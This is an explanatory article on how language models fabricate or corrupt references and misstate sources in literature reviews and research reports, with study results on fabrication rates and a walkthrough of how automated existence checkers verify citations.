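# Checking AI-written literature reviews and research reports claim by claim

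## What has to be checked in a cited report

Claim-by-claim checking means comparing each statement in a cited report with the sources cited for it. A literature review gathers what published studies have found on a question, and a research report often adds web pages, official documents and data. The citations in both let readers check the original sources. Researchers in medicine have checked human-written articles this way since the 1980s. Baethge and Jergas (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, describe their field's distinction between citation errors, which are technical slips such as a misspelled author name or a wrong page number, and quotation errors, which misrepresent the content of the source. Language models now write reviews and reports too, with dozens of references at a time, and they sometimes cite works that don't exist, an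 error that neither term fits well.

### How a model comes to write a reference

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict which word or piece of a word is likely to come next. It writes by repeating that prediction, each time adding the result to the text so far. If asked for a reference with no other help, it produces a surname that suits the topic, a year, a title and a journal in the same way. It looks nothing up, and training leaves it with a large set of numerical settings rather than a catalogue of publications. Some of the references are correct, but Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Where Fake Citations Are Made* that a model working from memory alone cannot distinguish confident recall from confident fabrication. A confident tone is therefore not evidence that a reference is correct.

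A deep research agent is an AI system that searches the web in many steps and writes a long report with citations. Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents*, reduce its operation to three actions: search the web, open a page, and stop. A search returns titles, addresses and short extracts, while opening a page retrieves its full text. After each step, the program chooses the next one without human input. Two product managers at Google DeepMind, Haas and Basu Mallick (2025), describe the same loop in *Build with Gemini Deep Research*. Their company's agent forms queries, reads the results, looks for gaps and searches again. The model then writes the report from what it has gathered. On the help page for its rival product, *Deep research in ChatGPT*, OpenAI promises citations or source links "so you can verify the information",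 which leaves the checking to the reader.

A model can cite a paper much more reliably with the page open than from memory, because it can copy the authors and title. But it still copies by predicting each word, so it can make mistakes. *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations* (Szeider, 2026) describes a model with web search that changed the author name Ma'mon Abu Hammad to the more familiar-looking "Manal Abu Hammad" and made up page numbers when it could not find the real ones. Szeider proposes having the model choose the right database record and ordinary software copy that record directly into the reference list.

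In some systems, the agent that writes the report may cite a page without having seen its text. The setup in *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) divides the work among several agents, and the one that writes the report uses a plan, one-page notes from the others and a list of web addresses. An error in the notes passes into the report with a genuine link attached.

### References, claims and pairs

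A reference is an entry that identifies a source: authors, title, venue (the journal, conference or website), year, and often an identifier or web address. A claim is a statement in a report that can be true or false, usually one sentence or part of one. A claim-source pair is one claim together with one source that the report cites for it. Here is a short passage with its reference list, all of it invented:

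> A 20-minute nap during a night shift reduces medication errors by hospital nurses (Harlow; Osei). It also speeds up their reactions and doesn't disturb their sleep the next day (Osei), so napping makes night care safer.
>
> Harlow, J. and Penn, R. "Planned naps and drug errors on a night ward." *Journal of Ward Routine*, 2019.
>
> Osei, A. "Rest breaks, alertness and recovery sleep in night nurses." *Night Nursing Quarterly*, 2021.

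The passage has three citations but only two references, because it cites Osei twice. It makes four claims: naps reduce medication errors, naps quicken reactions, naps leave the next day's sleep undisturbed, and napping makes night care safer. It has four claim-source pairs: errors with Harlow, errors with Osei, reactions with Osei, and sleep with Osei. The safety claim has no citation of its own, so it forms no pair, although it is the one a hospital manager would act on.

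A checker therefore looks up two works, makes four comparisons and still has to weigh a conclusion. Any error rate depends on whether it is calculated per reference or per pair. Baethge and Jergas note that authors often cite a reference more than once, so dividing the number of errors by the number of references, instead of by the number of times they are cited, may inflate the rate.

The count also depends on the convention for matching citations to claims. The second Osei citation follows two claims, and a strict reader could say that it covers only the nearer one, which would leave the claim about reactions without a source. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) treat a citation at the end of a passage as covering every uncited sentence before it in that passage. In *How Are Citations Wrong?*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) count each complete sentence containing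 at least one citation as one item, paired with the source passage that ought to justify it. On that rule, the claims about reactions, sleep and safety become a single item, which can be partly right. None of these conventions is wrong, but a checker has to choose one before starting, or two people will count different things in the same text.

### The four questions

Suppose everything in the passage before its conclusion is correct. Harlow and Penn followed 40 nurses in one intensive care unit and recorded fewer medication errors on nights with naps. Osei followed 60 nurses on general wards and found fewer errors, faster reactions on a test and no change in sleep the next day. A checker has four things to check, from easiest to hardest, and the passage can fail any one of them while the rest of it stays the same.

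The checker has to confirm that the cited work exists. In the failing case, nobody ever published "Planned naps and drug errors on a night ward", which makes the Harlow entry a fabricated reference, a reference to a work that does not exist. The checker searches library databases for the title and follows the identifier, if there is one, to see whether it leads to the cited work. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) describes suspected fabrications in which a plausible but nonexistent title comes with an identifier that leads to an unrelated paper. An empty search does not prove fabrication. Jung, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *Citation integrity in the AI era*, warn that automated screening covers books, guidelines and websites incompletely, and they want a person to check by hand when a search fails. A dead web link is also inconclusive,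 since the page may have gone offline or may never have existed.

A checker has to confirm that the details of each reference are right. Suppose Osei's study is real, but the report lists it with the wrong initial ("Osei, B."), the wrong year (2012) and the wrong journal. A reference like this, to a real work but with wrong details, is called a corrupted reference. The reader may fail to find the study, and the wrong person gets the credit. Corrupted references can be hard to tell from fabricated ones, because a title may be altered so much that the real paper is no longer recognisable. *CiteCheck* (2026), a tool for this stage, sorts references into exact matches, minor corruptions and major fabrications. Finding out whether a cited work exists and matches its description is called an existence check.

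Next comes a support check, which compares the claim with its source to see whether the source supports it. Somebody has to read Osei's study to do this. If she never recorded how the nurses slept the next day, the sentence about undisturbed sleep is a misattributed claim, one that the report credits to a real source that does not support it.

A pair can fail even when the source addresses the claim. Liu and colleagues distinguish nine types of failure, and several could easily occur with the nap study. The report might give a 30 per cent fall in errors where Osei found 10, reverse the direction of the result, or extend a finding about nurses to all hospital staff. It might also cite Osei for a sentence when the data support only half of it. Under the judging instructions in *CompareDR* (2026), this counts as partial support, never as full. The judge must also preserve every condition, date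 and denominator and supply no missing premise. Some failures are small, such as Baethge and Jergas's example of an article that referred to "42 patients" where the source had reported 42 abscesses in 40 patients.

A cited page can be on the right subject without supporting the claim, and the two are easy to confuse. Onweller and colleagues score separately whether the page covers the claim's topic and whether it contains the claim's specific facts, numbers and dates. They use a model judge, a language model that decides whether a source supports a claim, for both scores. Jung and colleagues would let software pick out likely mismatches but leave the verdict to an editor or a specialist. They rate the scope for automation as high for finding a work that has an identifier, but low to moderate for judging support, because that judgment involves the population studied, the outcome, and the size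 and direction of the effect.

The overall conclusion must also be fair to all the sources, and it can fail this check even when all four pairs pass. Imagine that Osei also found that nurses answered alarms more slowly for fifteen minutes after waking, and that neither study counted harm to patients. "Napping makes night care safer" would then be an overstated conclusion, one that is stronger or broader than the cited sources together allow. No single comparison would reveal this, because the report left out the slower responses and a checker who goes through the report's own claims has no reason to look for them. Yu and colleagues list related faults in deep research agents: ignoring conflicting sources, relying too heavily on one source, and filling gaps in the evidence from the model's memory. *Artificial Intelligence in Medical Writing*, a paper on medical manuscripts, adds distorted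 descriptions of risk and the omission of important groups of patients. The nap passage would have that last fault if, for example, nurses over fifty had shown no benefit and the report didn't mention it.

### Why one answer does not settle the next

People often call several of these failures "hallucination". *Do AI chatbots find what experts would?* (2026) finds that the word covers three distinct problems: wrong details on a real publication, references that lead to no publication, and misattribution. Using one word for all three makes it easy to miss that a checker needs different evidence for each. A catalogue entry shows that Osei's study exists and who wrote it, but the checker needs the text of the study to confirm that she measured sleep, and must compare the texts of both studies to check the conclusion about safety.

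Every entry in a reference list can pass a lookup even when the report is full of unsupported claims. *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a set of test questions for research agents, therefore checks first whether a citation's identifier leads to a real work and then whether that work supports the claim. *CiteCheck* is likewise described as a complement to claim checking, not a substitute for it.

Failing one check also doesn't settle the later ones. If the Osei entry gives the wrong year, the claim about sleep may still hold up once the checker has found the study. If the cited work by Harlow and Penn does not exist, naps may still reduce medication errors, and Osei's study may be good evidence that they do. Whether a claim is true is a separate question from whether the cited source supports it. *CompareDR* therefore calls for two verdicts, one on the citation using only the sources given in the report,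 and one on the fact using everything available. Only a nonexistent work necessarily ends the support check for that claim and source, because the checker has nothing to read.

### Why a false reference looks sound

The invented Harlow entry looks real, with two authors, a specific title, a journal and a year in the usual order. In *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026) examined invented references by hand and describe how plausible parts are combined into a false reference. Real-sounding surnames from the field form an author list that matches no paper. A respectable journal is paired with a title it never published. An identifier has the correct pattern of digits but leads nowhere. Sometimes the title paraphrases a real one so closely that a specialist may feel sure of having seen it.

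Language models can produce convincing references to papers that don't exist because next-word prediction reproduces the patterns of a reference list well, such as which names go with which topics and what a title in nursing research sounds like. Whether a particular paper exists is not a pattern of that sort. Readers tend to take a complete, tidy entry as a sign that somebody consulted the work. That was reasonable when a person had to type the entry out, but a program can produce the same entry whether or not the work exists. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) calls fabricated references "nearly indistinguishable from legitimate citations without independent verification".

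People and software both make mistakes when checking a report, and two measures describe those mistakes. Sensitivity, also known as recall, is the share of the items sought that a check finds. A check that catches 8 of the 10 false references in a report has a sensitivity of 80 per cent. The false alarm rate is the share of sound items that the check flags. If the same report has 90 sound references and the check flags 9 of them, the rate is 10 per cent.

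## Why models write false references, and how often

When a model writes a reference from memory, it predicts it from left to right, basing each piece on the request and the pieces before it. If a user asks for papers on naps during night shifts, the first surname makes some co-authors more likely, the authors and year narrow the likely titles, and the title makes a particular journal likely. The volume, page numbers and identifier then follow that journal's format.

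### How the parts come from different papers

The probability of a particular entry is a product, with one factor for each part:

P(entry) = P(authors | request) × P(year | request, authors) × P(title | request, authors, year) × P(journal | everything so far) × ...

The vertical bar means "given", so the second factor is the probability of that year given the request and the authors. No factor measures whether the parts belong to the same paper. If a real reference appeared thousands of times in the training text, each part makes the next almost certain, starting with the first author's name, and the model reproduces the reference. If the paper appeared only a few times, several papers provide plausible continuations at each step, and the model can pick one from the wrong paper. It then fits the remaining parts to that wrong piece.

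Niimi (2025), in *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, traced one such mixed reference to its sources. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, was asked for recent papers on RFM analysis, a marketing method that sorts customers by how recently, how often and how much they buy. It returned a 2010 article by four authors in a marketing journal, but no such article exists. Two of the surnames came from one real study, the opening of the title ("RFM and CLV") from another and the journal from a third. The model invented the rest of the title and the numbers.

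The same false title can therefore turn up with different details. In *Tracing the social half-life of a zombie citation*, Williamson (2026) describes a manuscript, received by a journal he helps to edit, that cited a 2021 article under his name, "Education governance and datafication". He had never written it, although he does work on those subjects. A web search then turned up the same title with a second author, another journal and the year 2022. Digital Humanities Now's *How unique are hallucinated citations offered by generative Artificial Intelligence models?* summarises a follow-up study of this citation, which describes such references as predictable products of the way models generate text.

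Most invented references vary more between runs than Williamson's phantom. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* put the same requests to ten commercial models three times each. When a reference appeared in only one of a model's three answers, it matched a real publication 29 per cent of the time, compared with 89 per cent when it appeared in two or more. A model is likely to produce the same entry in every run for a real paper that is common in its training text, while an invented mixture depends on which words the model happens to pick. Repetition is therefore decent evidence that a work exists, although Williamson's phantom would have passed that test.

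Chen and colleagues looked for the causes inside Qwen2.5-32B, an openly available model from the Chinese company Alibaba. They trained simple classifiers to tell from the model's internal activity whether a given field of a reference, such as the title, was wrong. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, each classifier scored between 0.81 and 0.92 on its own field and between 0.46 and 0.59 on the others. The activity that accompanies a wrong author list therefore has little in common with the activity that accompanies a wrong title, which fits the idea that a model puts the parts together separately. A second model, from the French company Mistral, showed more overlap. Chen and colleagues also found 224 units in the network whose activity accompanied wrong titles. Multiplying that activity by four cut the share of correct titles from 76 to 5 per cent, and switching the units off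 raised it to 83 per cent. The gain is modest and comes from ten topics, so the experiment is more useful as evidence about the mechanism than as a way to fix the problem.

Models get some parts of a reference wrong much more often than others. Chen and colleagues collected about 108,000 references from nine open models on 50 computer science topics, then checked them against a large open catalogue and, in doubtful cases, the web. In lists of fifteen, no model got the authors right in more than 14 per cent of its entries. Qwen2.5-32B, the best of the nine, got 40 per cent of titles right, 13 per cent of author lists, and 8 per cent of entries overall. Citation style made no measurable difference.

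Niimi's finer breakdown suggests why author lists are so often wrong. GPT-4.1 got titles and first authors right for moderately cited papers, but it almost always got co-authors and journals wrong until a paper had about 1,000 citations. Its accuracy on years did not improve with citations. Niimi attributes this to the model guessing the year from the period when the subject was being actively studied, a guess that will often be right by luck.

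The fields also tend to be right together. In lists of five, Qwen2.5-32B was right on 16 per cent of author lists, 46 per cent of titles, 43 per cent of years, 40 per cent of venues and 55 per cent of identifiers. If the fields were independent, all of them would be right in 0.7 per cent of entries. The actual figure was 10.5 per cent.

### Little-known subjects

Whether a model reproduces a reference correctly depends largely on how often its training text mentioned the paper, which the paper's citation count roughly indicates. Niimi asked GPT-4.1 for five recent papers on each of twenty computer science subjects and looked up all 100 by hand. Fifteen references were entirely correct, 68 were corrupted references to real papers, and 17 matched nothing. Among the real papers, the generated references matched the true records more closely as the logarithm of the citation count rose (a correlation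 of 0.75). A fitted curve puts the shift from inventing details to reproducing them at about 90 citations, and near-perfect copies began at 1,248.

Those thresholds come from 100 references in one discipline, so I would not treat them as exact in others. But *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* reports that the median paper in the four fields it covers has between 50 and 100 citations, so a typical paper's citation count is near or below the level at which GPT-4.1 still made up references.

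Models can get references wrong even when the papers are famous. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues published "Generative adversarial nets" in 2014 and "Generative adversarial networks" in 2020, both very highly cited. GPT-4.1 produced a reference to a 2023 article, "Generative Adversarial Nets: A Review and New Perspectives", with most of the right authors but a title that matches neither paper. Niimi attributes this error to interference between similar records.

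Differences between subjects fit the same explanation. Chen and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-32B got almost no titles right on some computer science topics and over 90 per cent on others. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* found no confirmed match for 27 per cent of references in artificial intelligence and language processing, 39 per cent in biomedicine, 42 per cent in climate and environmental science, and 50 per cent in structural engineering, where most papers require a subscription. All ten models did worse when asked for "recent and influential" work than for "seminal and foundational" work. New papers have had less time to accumulate mentions, and some appeared after the training data ended.

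Comparing topics within one discipline removes some of the other differences between fields. For *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication* (2025), Linardon, Jarman and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o write six literature reviews in June 2025. They requested a general review and a review of digital treatments for each of three mental disorders, with at least 20 citations per review. They searched several databases for each of the 176 references and, if that failed, checked the relevant journal issue. They judged 35 references, or 20 per cent, to be fabricated.

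The rate of fabricated references was 6 per cent for major depression (4 of 68), 28 per cent for binge eating disorder (17 of 60) and 29 per cent for body dysmorphic disorder (14 of 48), a preoccupation with imagined or slight flaws in one's appearance. Depression has by far the largest literature of the three. Narrowing the subject had a less consistent effect. The specialised review had more fabrications than the general one for binge eating disorder (46 against 17 per cent), but fewer for body dysmorphic disorder (24 against 32 per cent). Each of these figures comes from a single answer. References in one answer share a context, so errors in them may occur together. The study's significance tests treat every reference as a separate trial, and so probably overstate how certain the differences are.

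### Rates from memory alone

In an early measurement from 2023, Walters and Wilder gave 42 topics to two OpenAI models and found that 55 per cent of GPT-3.5's references and 18 per cent of GPT-4's were fabricated, according to Linardon and colleagues. *ChatGPT Hallucinates when Attributing Answers* (2023) analysed 450 references on agricultural technology and found real researchers, including prominent medical scientists, credited with papers that nobody could locate.

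Later models still fabricate references when they have to work from memory, at very different rates. In *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models*, Seifi and Seyfi (2026) tested three models on 10 March 2026 with search turned off. They asked each model for ten references, published in 2020 or later, on each of ten topics in neurocritical care (the intensive treatment of brain injury and stroke), and explicitly told it not to fabricate. Two specialists scored all 300 references without knowing which model had written each one, and agreed on 286.

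OpenAI's GPT-5.3 fabricated 27 per cent of its references, DeepSeek-V3 fabricated 8 per cent, and xAI's Grok-4 fabricated 50 per cent. The share of references with any error, even a wrong page number, was 69 per cent for GPT-5.3, 23 per cent for DeepSeek-V3 and 73 per cent for Grok-4. DeepSeek-V3 clearly did better than the other two, but the difference in fabrication between GPT-5.3 and Grok-4 could be due to chance once the analysis accounts for references in the same answer going wrong together.

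Seifi and Seyfi suggest that models fabricate fewer references on topics with large, well-known trials. Across the three models, 7 per cent of references on blood pressure after a brain haemorrhage were fabricated, against 50 per cent on monitoring the brain with several instruments at once. Seifi and Seyfi call this exploratory, and results also varied widely between models on the same topic. On dangerously raised pressure in the skull, Grok-4 fabricated none of its ten references and GPT-5.3 fabricated seven. A thin literature can't explain that difference. With one run per topic, we can't tell whether the models differ in what they reproduce or Grok-4 did better by chance.

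A model's general ability is also a poor guide to how often it writes false references. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, the share of references without a confirmed match fell from 45 per cent with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini to 11 per cent with the later GPT-5-mini, but rose from 49 to 57 per cent between two versions of Anthropic's small model Haiku. Chen and colleagues found that models with extra training on a stronger model's worked reasoning recalled references worse than their ordinary counterparts. For one model, the share of entries correct overall fell from 2.9 to 0.4 per cent.

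### Long lists

When asked for more references, models usually get a larger share of them wrong. All nine models that Chen and colleagues tested gave a smaller share of correct titles in lists of fifteen than in lists of five, though the size of the drop varied. Qwen2.5-32B fell from 46 to 40 per cent, while a newer model in the same family fell from 57 to 33 per cent.

Longer lists have higher error rates partly because later entries are less reliable. Across all nine models, the first two references were the most reliable, and the error rate jumped at the third and then stayed roughly level. The best-known papers on a subject are the most likely continuations and tend to come first. A list of five has three entries after the first two, while a list of fifteen has thirteen, so the longer list has a higher average error rate even if its fifteenth entry is no worse than its fourth.

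According to *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026), however, the *GhostCite* (2026) benchmark of 13 models found false-reference rates from 14 to 95 per cent and no consistent relation between the rate and the number of references requested. One possible explanation, though only a guess, is that a drop after the second entry would be hard to see if the benchmark compared only fairly long lists. The effect of list length seems real for the models that Chen and colleagues tested, but it may not hold for all models.

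In *Comparative evaluation of artificial intelligence–assisted literature search tools*, Di Febo, Jeanneret Medina and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT-5 with web search enabled on four questions about cardiac resynchronisation therapy, in which a pacemaker coordinates the two sides of a failing heart. They worded each question four ways and asked for ten references each time. They checked every reference by hand and found none fabricated. Some had minor errors in titles, authors and identifiers, but each led to a real article.

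They then asked ChatGPT-5 for longer lists of 14, 11, 22 and 12 references, matching the number of studies in a published systematic review on each question. Ten of the 59 references (17 per cent) were fabricated, and all ten came after the eleventh entry in their list. Nine of them were among the last eleven references in the list of 22, which was on a broad and still emerging question.

Without that one list, the rate is 1 in 37, or about 3 per cent. The list of 14, on an established question, continued past the eleventh entry without a fabrication. The effects of list length and subject novelty can't be separated here, because the longest list was also on an emerging question. The request for longer lists also added limits on study type and date. Each request ran only once.

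In the study by Di Febo and colleagues, the number of references requested probably exceeded the number the program had found, and the model kept writing entries until it had as many as it was asked for. They suggest that fabrication begins when the request exceeds the evidence that exists, but their own design counts against this, because the systematic review had found 22 studies of the right kind.

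### What search leaves wrong

A model with access to search can still give false references. It may search and then fill up the list from memory, or it may answer entirely from memory. In ordinary use, ChatGPT determines automatically whether to search.

The model can miscopy a reference even with the right page open, as in Szeider's example of the altered author name. The search results may also contain false references. Williamson found his phantom article through an ordinary web search, and a program that searched for the same title could find the same listing and treat it as confirmation that the article exists.

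Tay's *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025* describes a remedy for miscopying much like Szeider's. The model writes only a short unique code after each claim, and ordinary software checks that the code belongs to a document the search retrieved before replacing it with the full reference. The check would not catch a false entry in the database.

*Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* (Bernstein, Bol and colleagues, 2026) shows what references a user of the standard product might have received in February and March 2026. The researchers turned 70 recommendations from four guidelines of the American Academy of Orthopaedic Surgeons into questions. Five medical students each put all 70 to ChatGPT-5 from their own paid accounts and asked for supporting references. Search was available, but the researchers did not record when the program used it. The 350 answers contained 2,736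 references, typically eight per answer.

Of the 2,736 references, 195 (7.13 per cent) counted as fabricated, and 1,350 (49.34 per cent) were correct in all seven details checked. The study treated the other 1,191 (44 per cent) as real but with something wrong or missing. The PubMed number, which identifies an article in the main medical database, was wrong most often, in 37 per cent of references. Titles were wrong in 31 per cent, page numbers in 27 per cent, authors in 16 per cent and years in 7 per cent.

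Only 28 of the 350 answers (8 per cent) had every reference fully correct. With eight references per answer, fewer than 1 in 100 answers would have been fully correct if errors were independent, so the errors were concentrated in some answers.

ChatGPT-5's errors look familiar. It cut titles short, merged the titles of similar studies, and credited papers to researchers who had worked on related ones. When it got the journal wrong, it often got the volume and pages wrong too, as the left-to-right account predicts. It appeared to cite well-known studies with distinctive titles more accurately. But it named the right authors far more often than models did in Chen and colleagues' memory-only tests. Search may be the reason, but the models, the subject and the scoring also differed.

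### Why the rates differ so much

The table compares the counts from Bernstein and colleagues, Di Febo and colleagues, Seifi and Seyfi, and Linardon and colleagues. The last column gives the share of all references, including fabricated ones, that were fully correct.

| Test | Search | References | Counted as fabricated if | Fabricated | Fully correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orthopaedics, ChatGPT-5 | available, use not recorded | 2,736 | nonexistent, missing from PubMed, or PubMed number leads to no study | 7% | 49% |
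| Cardiology, ChatGPT-5, up to ten per list | on | 154 | no source found by title or identifier | 0% | not reported |
| Cardiology, ChatGPT-5, longer lists | on | 59 | no source found by title or identifier | 17% | not reported |
| Neurocritical care, GPT-5.3 | off | 100 | not found in any of several databases | 27% | 31% |
| Neurocritical care, DeepSeek-V3 | off | 100 | not found in any of several databases | 8% | 77% |
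| Neurocritical care, Grok-4 | off | 100 | not found in any of several databases | 50% | 27% |
| Mental health, GPT-4o | no retrieval prompt | 176 | no real work close to the title and authors | 20% | 44% |

Of the two studies of ChatGPT-5, the orthopaedic one found 7 per cent of references fabricated and the cardiology one found none. List length can't explain the difference, because the orthopaedic lists were usually shorter than ten references. The definition of fabrication may explain much of it. The orthopaedic study would count a genuine book chapter, or an article in a journal that PubMed does not index, as fabricated, while the cardiology study would count it as real. The cardiology result also excludes errors in details, since the investigators corrected small errors and did not count them. The difference in subjects may also contribute, and ChatGPT-5 may have answered many of the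 orthopaedic questions without searching.

*How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* shows most clearly how much the definition of a false reference can change the measured rate, because it applied two rules to the same 69,557 references. Its software scored each reference from 0 to 100 against three databases, mostly on the similarity of the title, with smaller weights for authors and year. Requiring a score of 80 leaves 42 per cent of the references unmatched, while requiring 65 leaves 17 per cent. The looser rule accepts as real many corrupted references that the stricter one rejects for an altered title or a missing author.

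The ranking of the models also changes with the rule. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 ranks sixth of ten under the strict rule and last under the loose one. Only 6 per cent of the references that failed the strict rule bore no detectable resemblance to any indexed work, so the 42 per cent figure is not the share of papers that do not exist.

Graders add their own errors. In the orthopaedic study, one medical student marked each answer with no second reader, so we can't estimate how often the marking was wrong. The two specialists in neurocritical care agreed on 95 per cent of references and settled the rest by discussion. Software can also reject real references. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, a model with web search re-examined 75 references that the matching software had rejected, and 8 turned out to be real.

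Accuracy rates also depend on which references a study counts. Linardon and colleagues report that 55 per cent of references were accurate, but they count only the 141 real ones. The figure is 44 per cent if we count all 176, as Bernstein and colleagues would.

No two studies in the table differ in only one of these things, so the table can't show how much search alone reduces fabrication. A fair test would ask the same model the same questions with search on and off, several times each, and have two people grade every reference under one definition. Bernstein and colleagues recommend most of those steps for future work. They also decline to treat their 7.13 per cent as an improvement on the 7.9 per cent that an earlier study found with GPT-4o mini, because the questions, accounts and search settings were different.

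None of the four medical tests ran later than March 2026, and companies replace their models every few months. Newer models may well do better, but the rise in false references between the two Haiku versions is a reason to test a new model before assuming that it does.

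## Checking that a reference exists

An existence check compares each entry in a reference list with a catalogue record of the work. Automatic checkers read the list from the file and split each entry into authors, title, year and venue. They follow any identifier, search databases for the title, score the closest result, and compare the authors and sometimes the year. Unresolved entries go to a web search or a person. Stringhini and Blackburn (2026), in *Is This the Real Life?*, report that Hallucinator, the free automatic checker they built while organising computing conferences, went through 9,777 references in 22 minutes. But errors can occur at every step, and many make a real reference look false.

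### From the file to the fields

Most reports arrive as PDFs, which store where the text sits on the page but usually don't mark where one reference ends and the next begins. Stringhini and Blackburn tried two PDF readers, found neither reliable, and wrote their own rules for 20 reference formats. The program has to work out where the author list stops and the title starts, rejoin words split across lines, and keep the journal's name out of the title. Denny, Barbre and colleagues (2026), in *Testing Our Foundations*, used a small language model for this when they checked computing education papers, but any person reviewing an entry went back to the original text.

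A parsing mistake can look like an invented reference. İlter (2026) withdrew a result for this reason in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*. The first version of the audit had reported that 17.0 per cent of the citations in 50 survey papers on language models led to no work. Its program often lost the space after an identifier, so it looked up the identifier and the following web address as a single string. It also mistook pieces of tables and captions for references, and it extracted no references from 16 of the papers.

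For the second version, İlter read the lists from the authors' source files, the plain text that software turns into the PDF. Of the 939 supposed phantoms, 652 led to the cited work, 208 matched no reference in the source files, and none was a fabrication. The 50 papers contained 13 fabricated references, but nine were in papers from which the first version had extracted nothing. A checker who can get the source file, or an export from the author's reference manager, should use it instead of the PDF.

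### Identifiers and titles

The most common identifier is the DOI (digital object identifier), a permanent code that a publisher registers for a work. Preprints, which authors post before or instead of journal publication, often have a number from the repository that hosts them. The program should fetch the title registered under the code and compare it with the cited title, because a false reference may use the code of another paper. A code that doesn't lead to a record is a warning sign, but real papers can have one. İlter found two references with unregistered codes that a publisher's website displays as DOIs.

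Checking identifiers alone catches few false references. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) presents a test set of 2,526 entries, built mostly by altering real references in 14 ways. On the largest part of this set, a program that only followed DOIs caught 22 per cent of the false entries and wrongly flagged 4 per cent of the sound ones. Fewer than half of the sound entries had a DOI.

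The program therefore also searches for the title. *CheckIfExist* (Abbonato, 2026), which presents a free checker of the same name, gives the sizes of two of the main databases. Crossref, where publishers register DOIs, has records of more than 140 million works, and Semantic Scholar covers more than 200 million papers. OpenAlex combines records from several sources. DBLP specialises in computer science and PubMed in medicine.

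No bibliographic database is complete. In one run of Hallucinator, DBLP held 1,941 of the 2,641 works it looked up, leaving more than a quarter to be checked through other databases and web search. Theses, technical reports, older papers and work from some publishers are often missing from every database. İlter reviewed 326 doubtful references by hand and found that 19 were real works missing from the databases, and another 79 were blog posts, model descriptions, theses and similar documents.

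The search returns the closest titles, and the program scores how close they are. A common measure counts the single-character changes needed to turn one title into the other:

similarity = 1 − (number of changes) ÷ (length of the longer title)

A model might cite Osei's invented study from the nap passage, "Rest breaks, alertness and recovery sleep in night nurses", as "Rest breaks, alertness and recovery sleep in night drivers". Ignoring spaces and punctuation, the longer title has 49 letters, and turning "nurses" into "drivers" takes five changes. The similarity is 1 − 5/49, or about 90 per cent, although the cited title describes a study that Osei never did.

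İlter's procedure shows how a program turns such scores into verdicts:

1. If the entry has a DOI, fetch the registered title and score it against the cited one. A score of 85 or more verifies the reference, and a score below 50 suggests that the code belongs to another work.
2. If the entry has a preprint number, score the cited title against both the latest title and the original one, because authors sometimes rename their preprints.
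3. If neither identifier confirms the work, search Crossref and OpenAlex and keep the best score. Again, 85 or more verifies the work, with a note if its identifier was wrong.
4. Record a best score between 50 and 85 as a partial match. Below 50, record "not found" if every database answered, and "not checked" if one of them failed to respond.

To handle cases like the night drivers, an extra rule requires every longer word in the cited title to have a close counterpart in the record, and "drivers" has none.

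This procedure verified 93 per cent of 9,281 references automatically, but it classed eight of the 13 fabrications as partial matches, along with many real papers with slightly different titles. Nine of the 13 were what İlter calls chimeric references, mixtures of real and invented details like the one Niimi traced. Two carried the correct preprint number of the paper they distorted, so looking up the number seemed to confirm them. In *Hallucination Detector*, Neralla and Lee (2026) found the same weakness in their own checker, where the missed fabrications were those that closely resembled a single real paper.

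### Authors, year and venue

Comparing authors catches many references that a title search would pass. Of the 30 false references that Denny and colleagues confirmed, 17 combined a real title with at least some invented authors. CheckIfExist lowers its score when the title fits (above 80) but the authors don't (below 90):

confidence = title score − 0.5 × (100 − author score)

A reference with a perfect title match and half the authors right scores 75, before further deductions for names that appear in no record. But the comparison only works if the title search finds the right paper. In İlter's audit, the comparison flagged only two of the nine chimeric references, because most of the others had titles so altered that the search didn't find the real work.

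Author lists also differ for innocent reasons. Denny and colleagues examined 828 references whose authors did not seem to match the publisher's database. In 229 of them, the printed reference was correct and the database's copy was wrong, sometimes because of an accented letter. Another 188 were acceptable variants. Stringhini and Blackburn traced other mismatches to book chapters listed under the book's editor, company reports listed under the company, and Crossref records with no authors.

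Years and venues are even weaker evidence, because the same conference goes by several names and a preprint may come out a year before the journal version. Hallucinator therefore ignores both fields, but RefChecker, another free tool, compares them. *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?* (2026), a paper on another subject, describes a RefChecker run on 26 of its own references. The tool reported no errors and 19 warnings, all caused by differences between preprint and published versions or between two forms of a venue's name.

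### Unresolved entries

A checker needs at least three verdicts. *RefVerifier* (2026), which describes a tool for peer reviewers, sorts references into validated, unvalidatable (an unpublished manuscript, for example) and suspicious, where the title and authors contradict the record. İlter's distinction between "not found" and "not checked" also matters, because databases limit how many queries a program may send and sometimes fail altogether, as OpenAlex did on the day of one of Stringhini and Blackburn's runs. A program that counts an unanswered query as "not found" will wrongly flag real papers as fabricated.

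Some tools pass the unresolved entries to a language model with web search. Russinovich describes how *RefChecker* does this: the model searches for a better source than the first database match, and the program rechecks the reference against whatever the model finds before giving a result. *Phantom References* (Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem, 2026) puts the cost of one large scan at about four US cents per paper.

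Having a model check every entry works less well. Kim and colleagues let Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 make up to five lookups per entry. The model caught 99 per cent of the false references, but its false alarm rate rose from 13 to 43 per cent because it tended to flag an entry as soon as one lookup found nothing. Without lookups, models also tend to wrongly flag papers newer than their training data. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 had a false alarm rate of 41 per cent on papers from 2021 to 2023 and 76 per cent on papers from 2024 and 2025.

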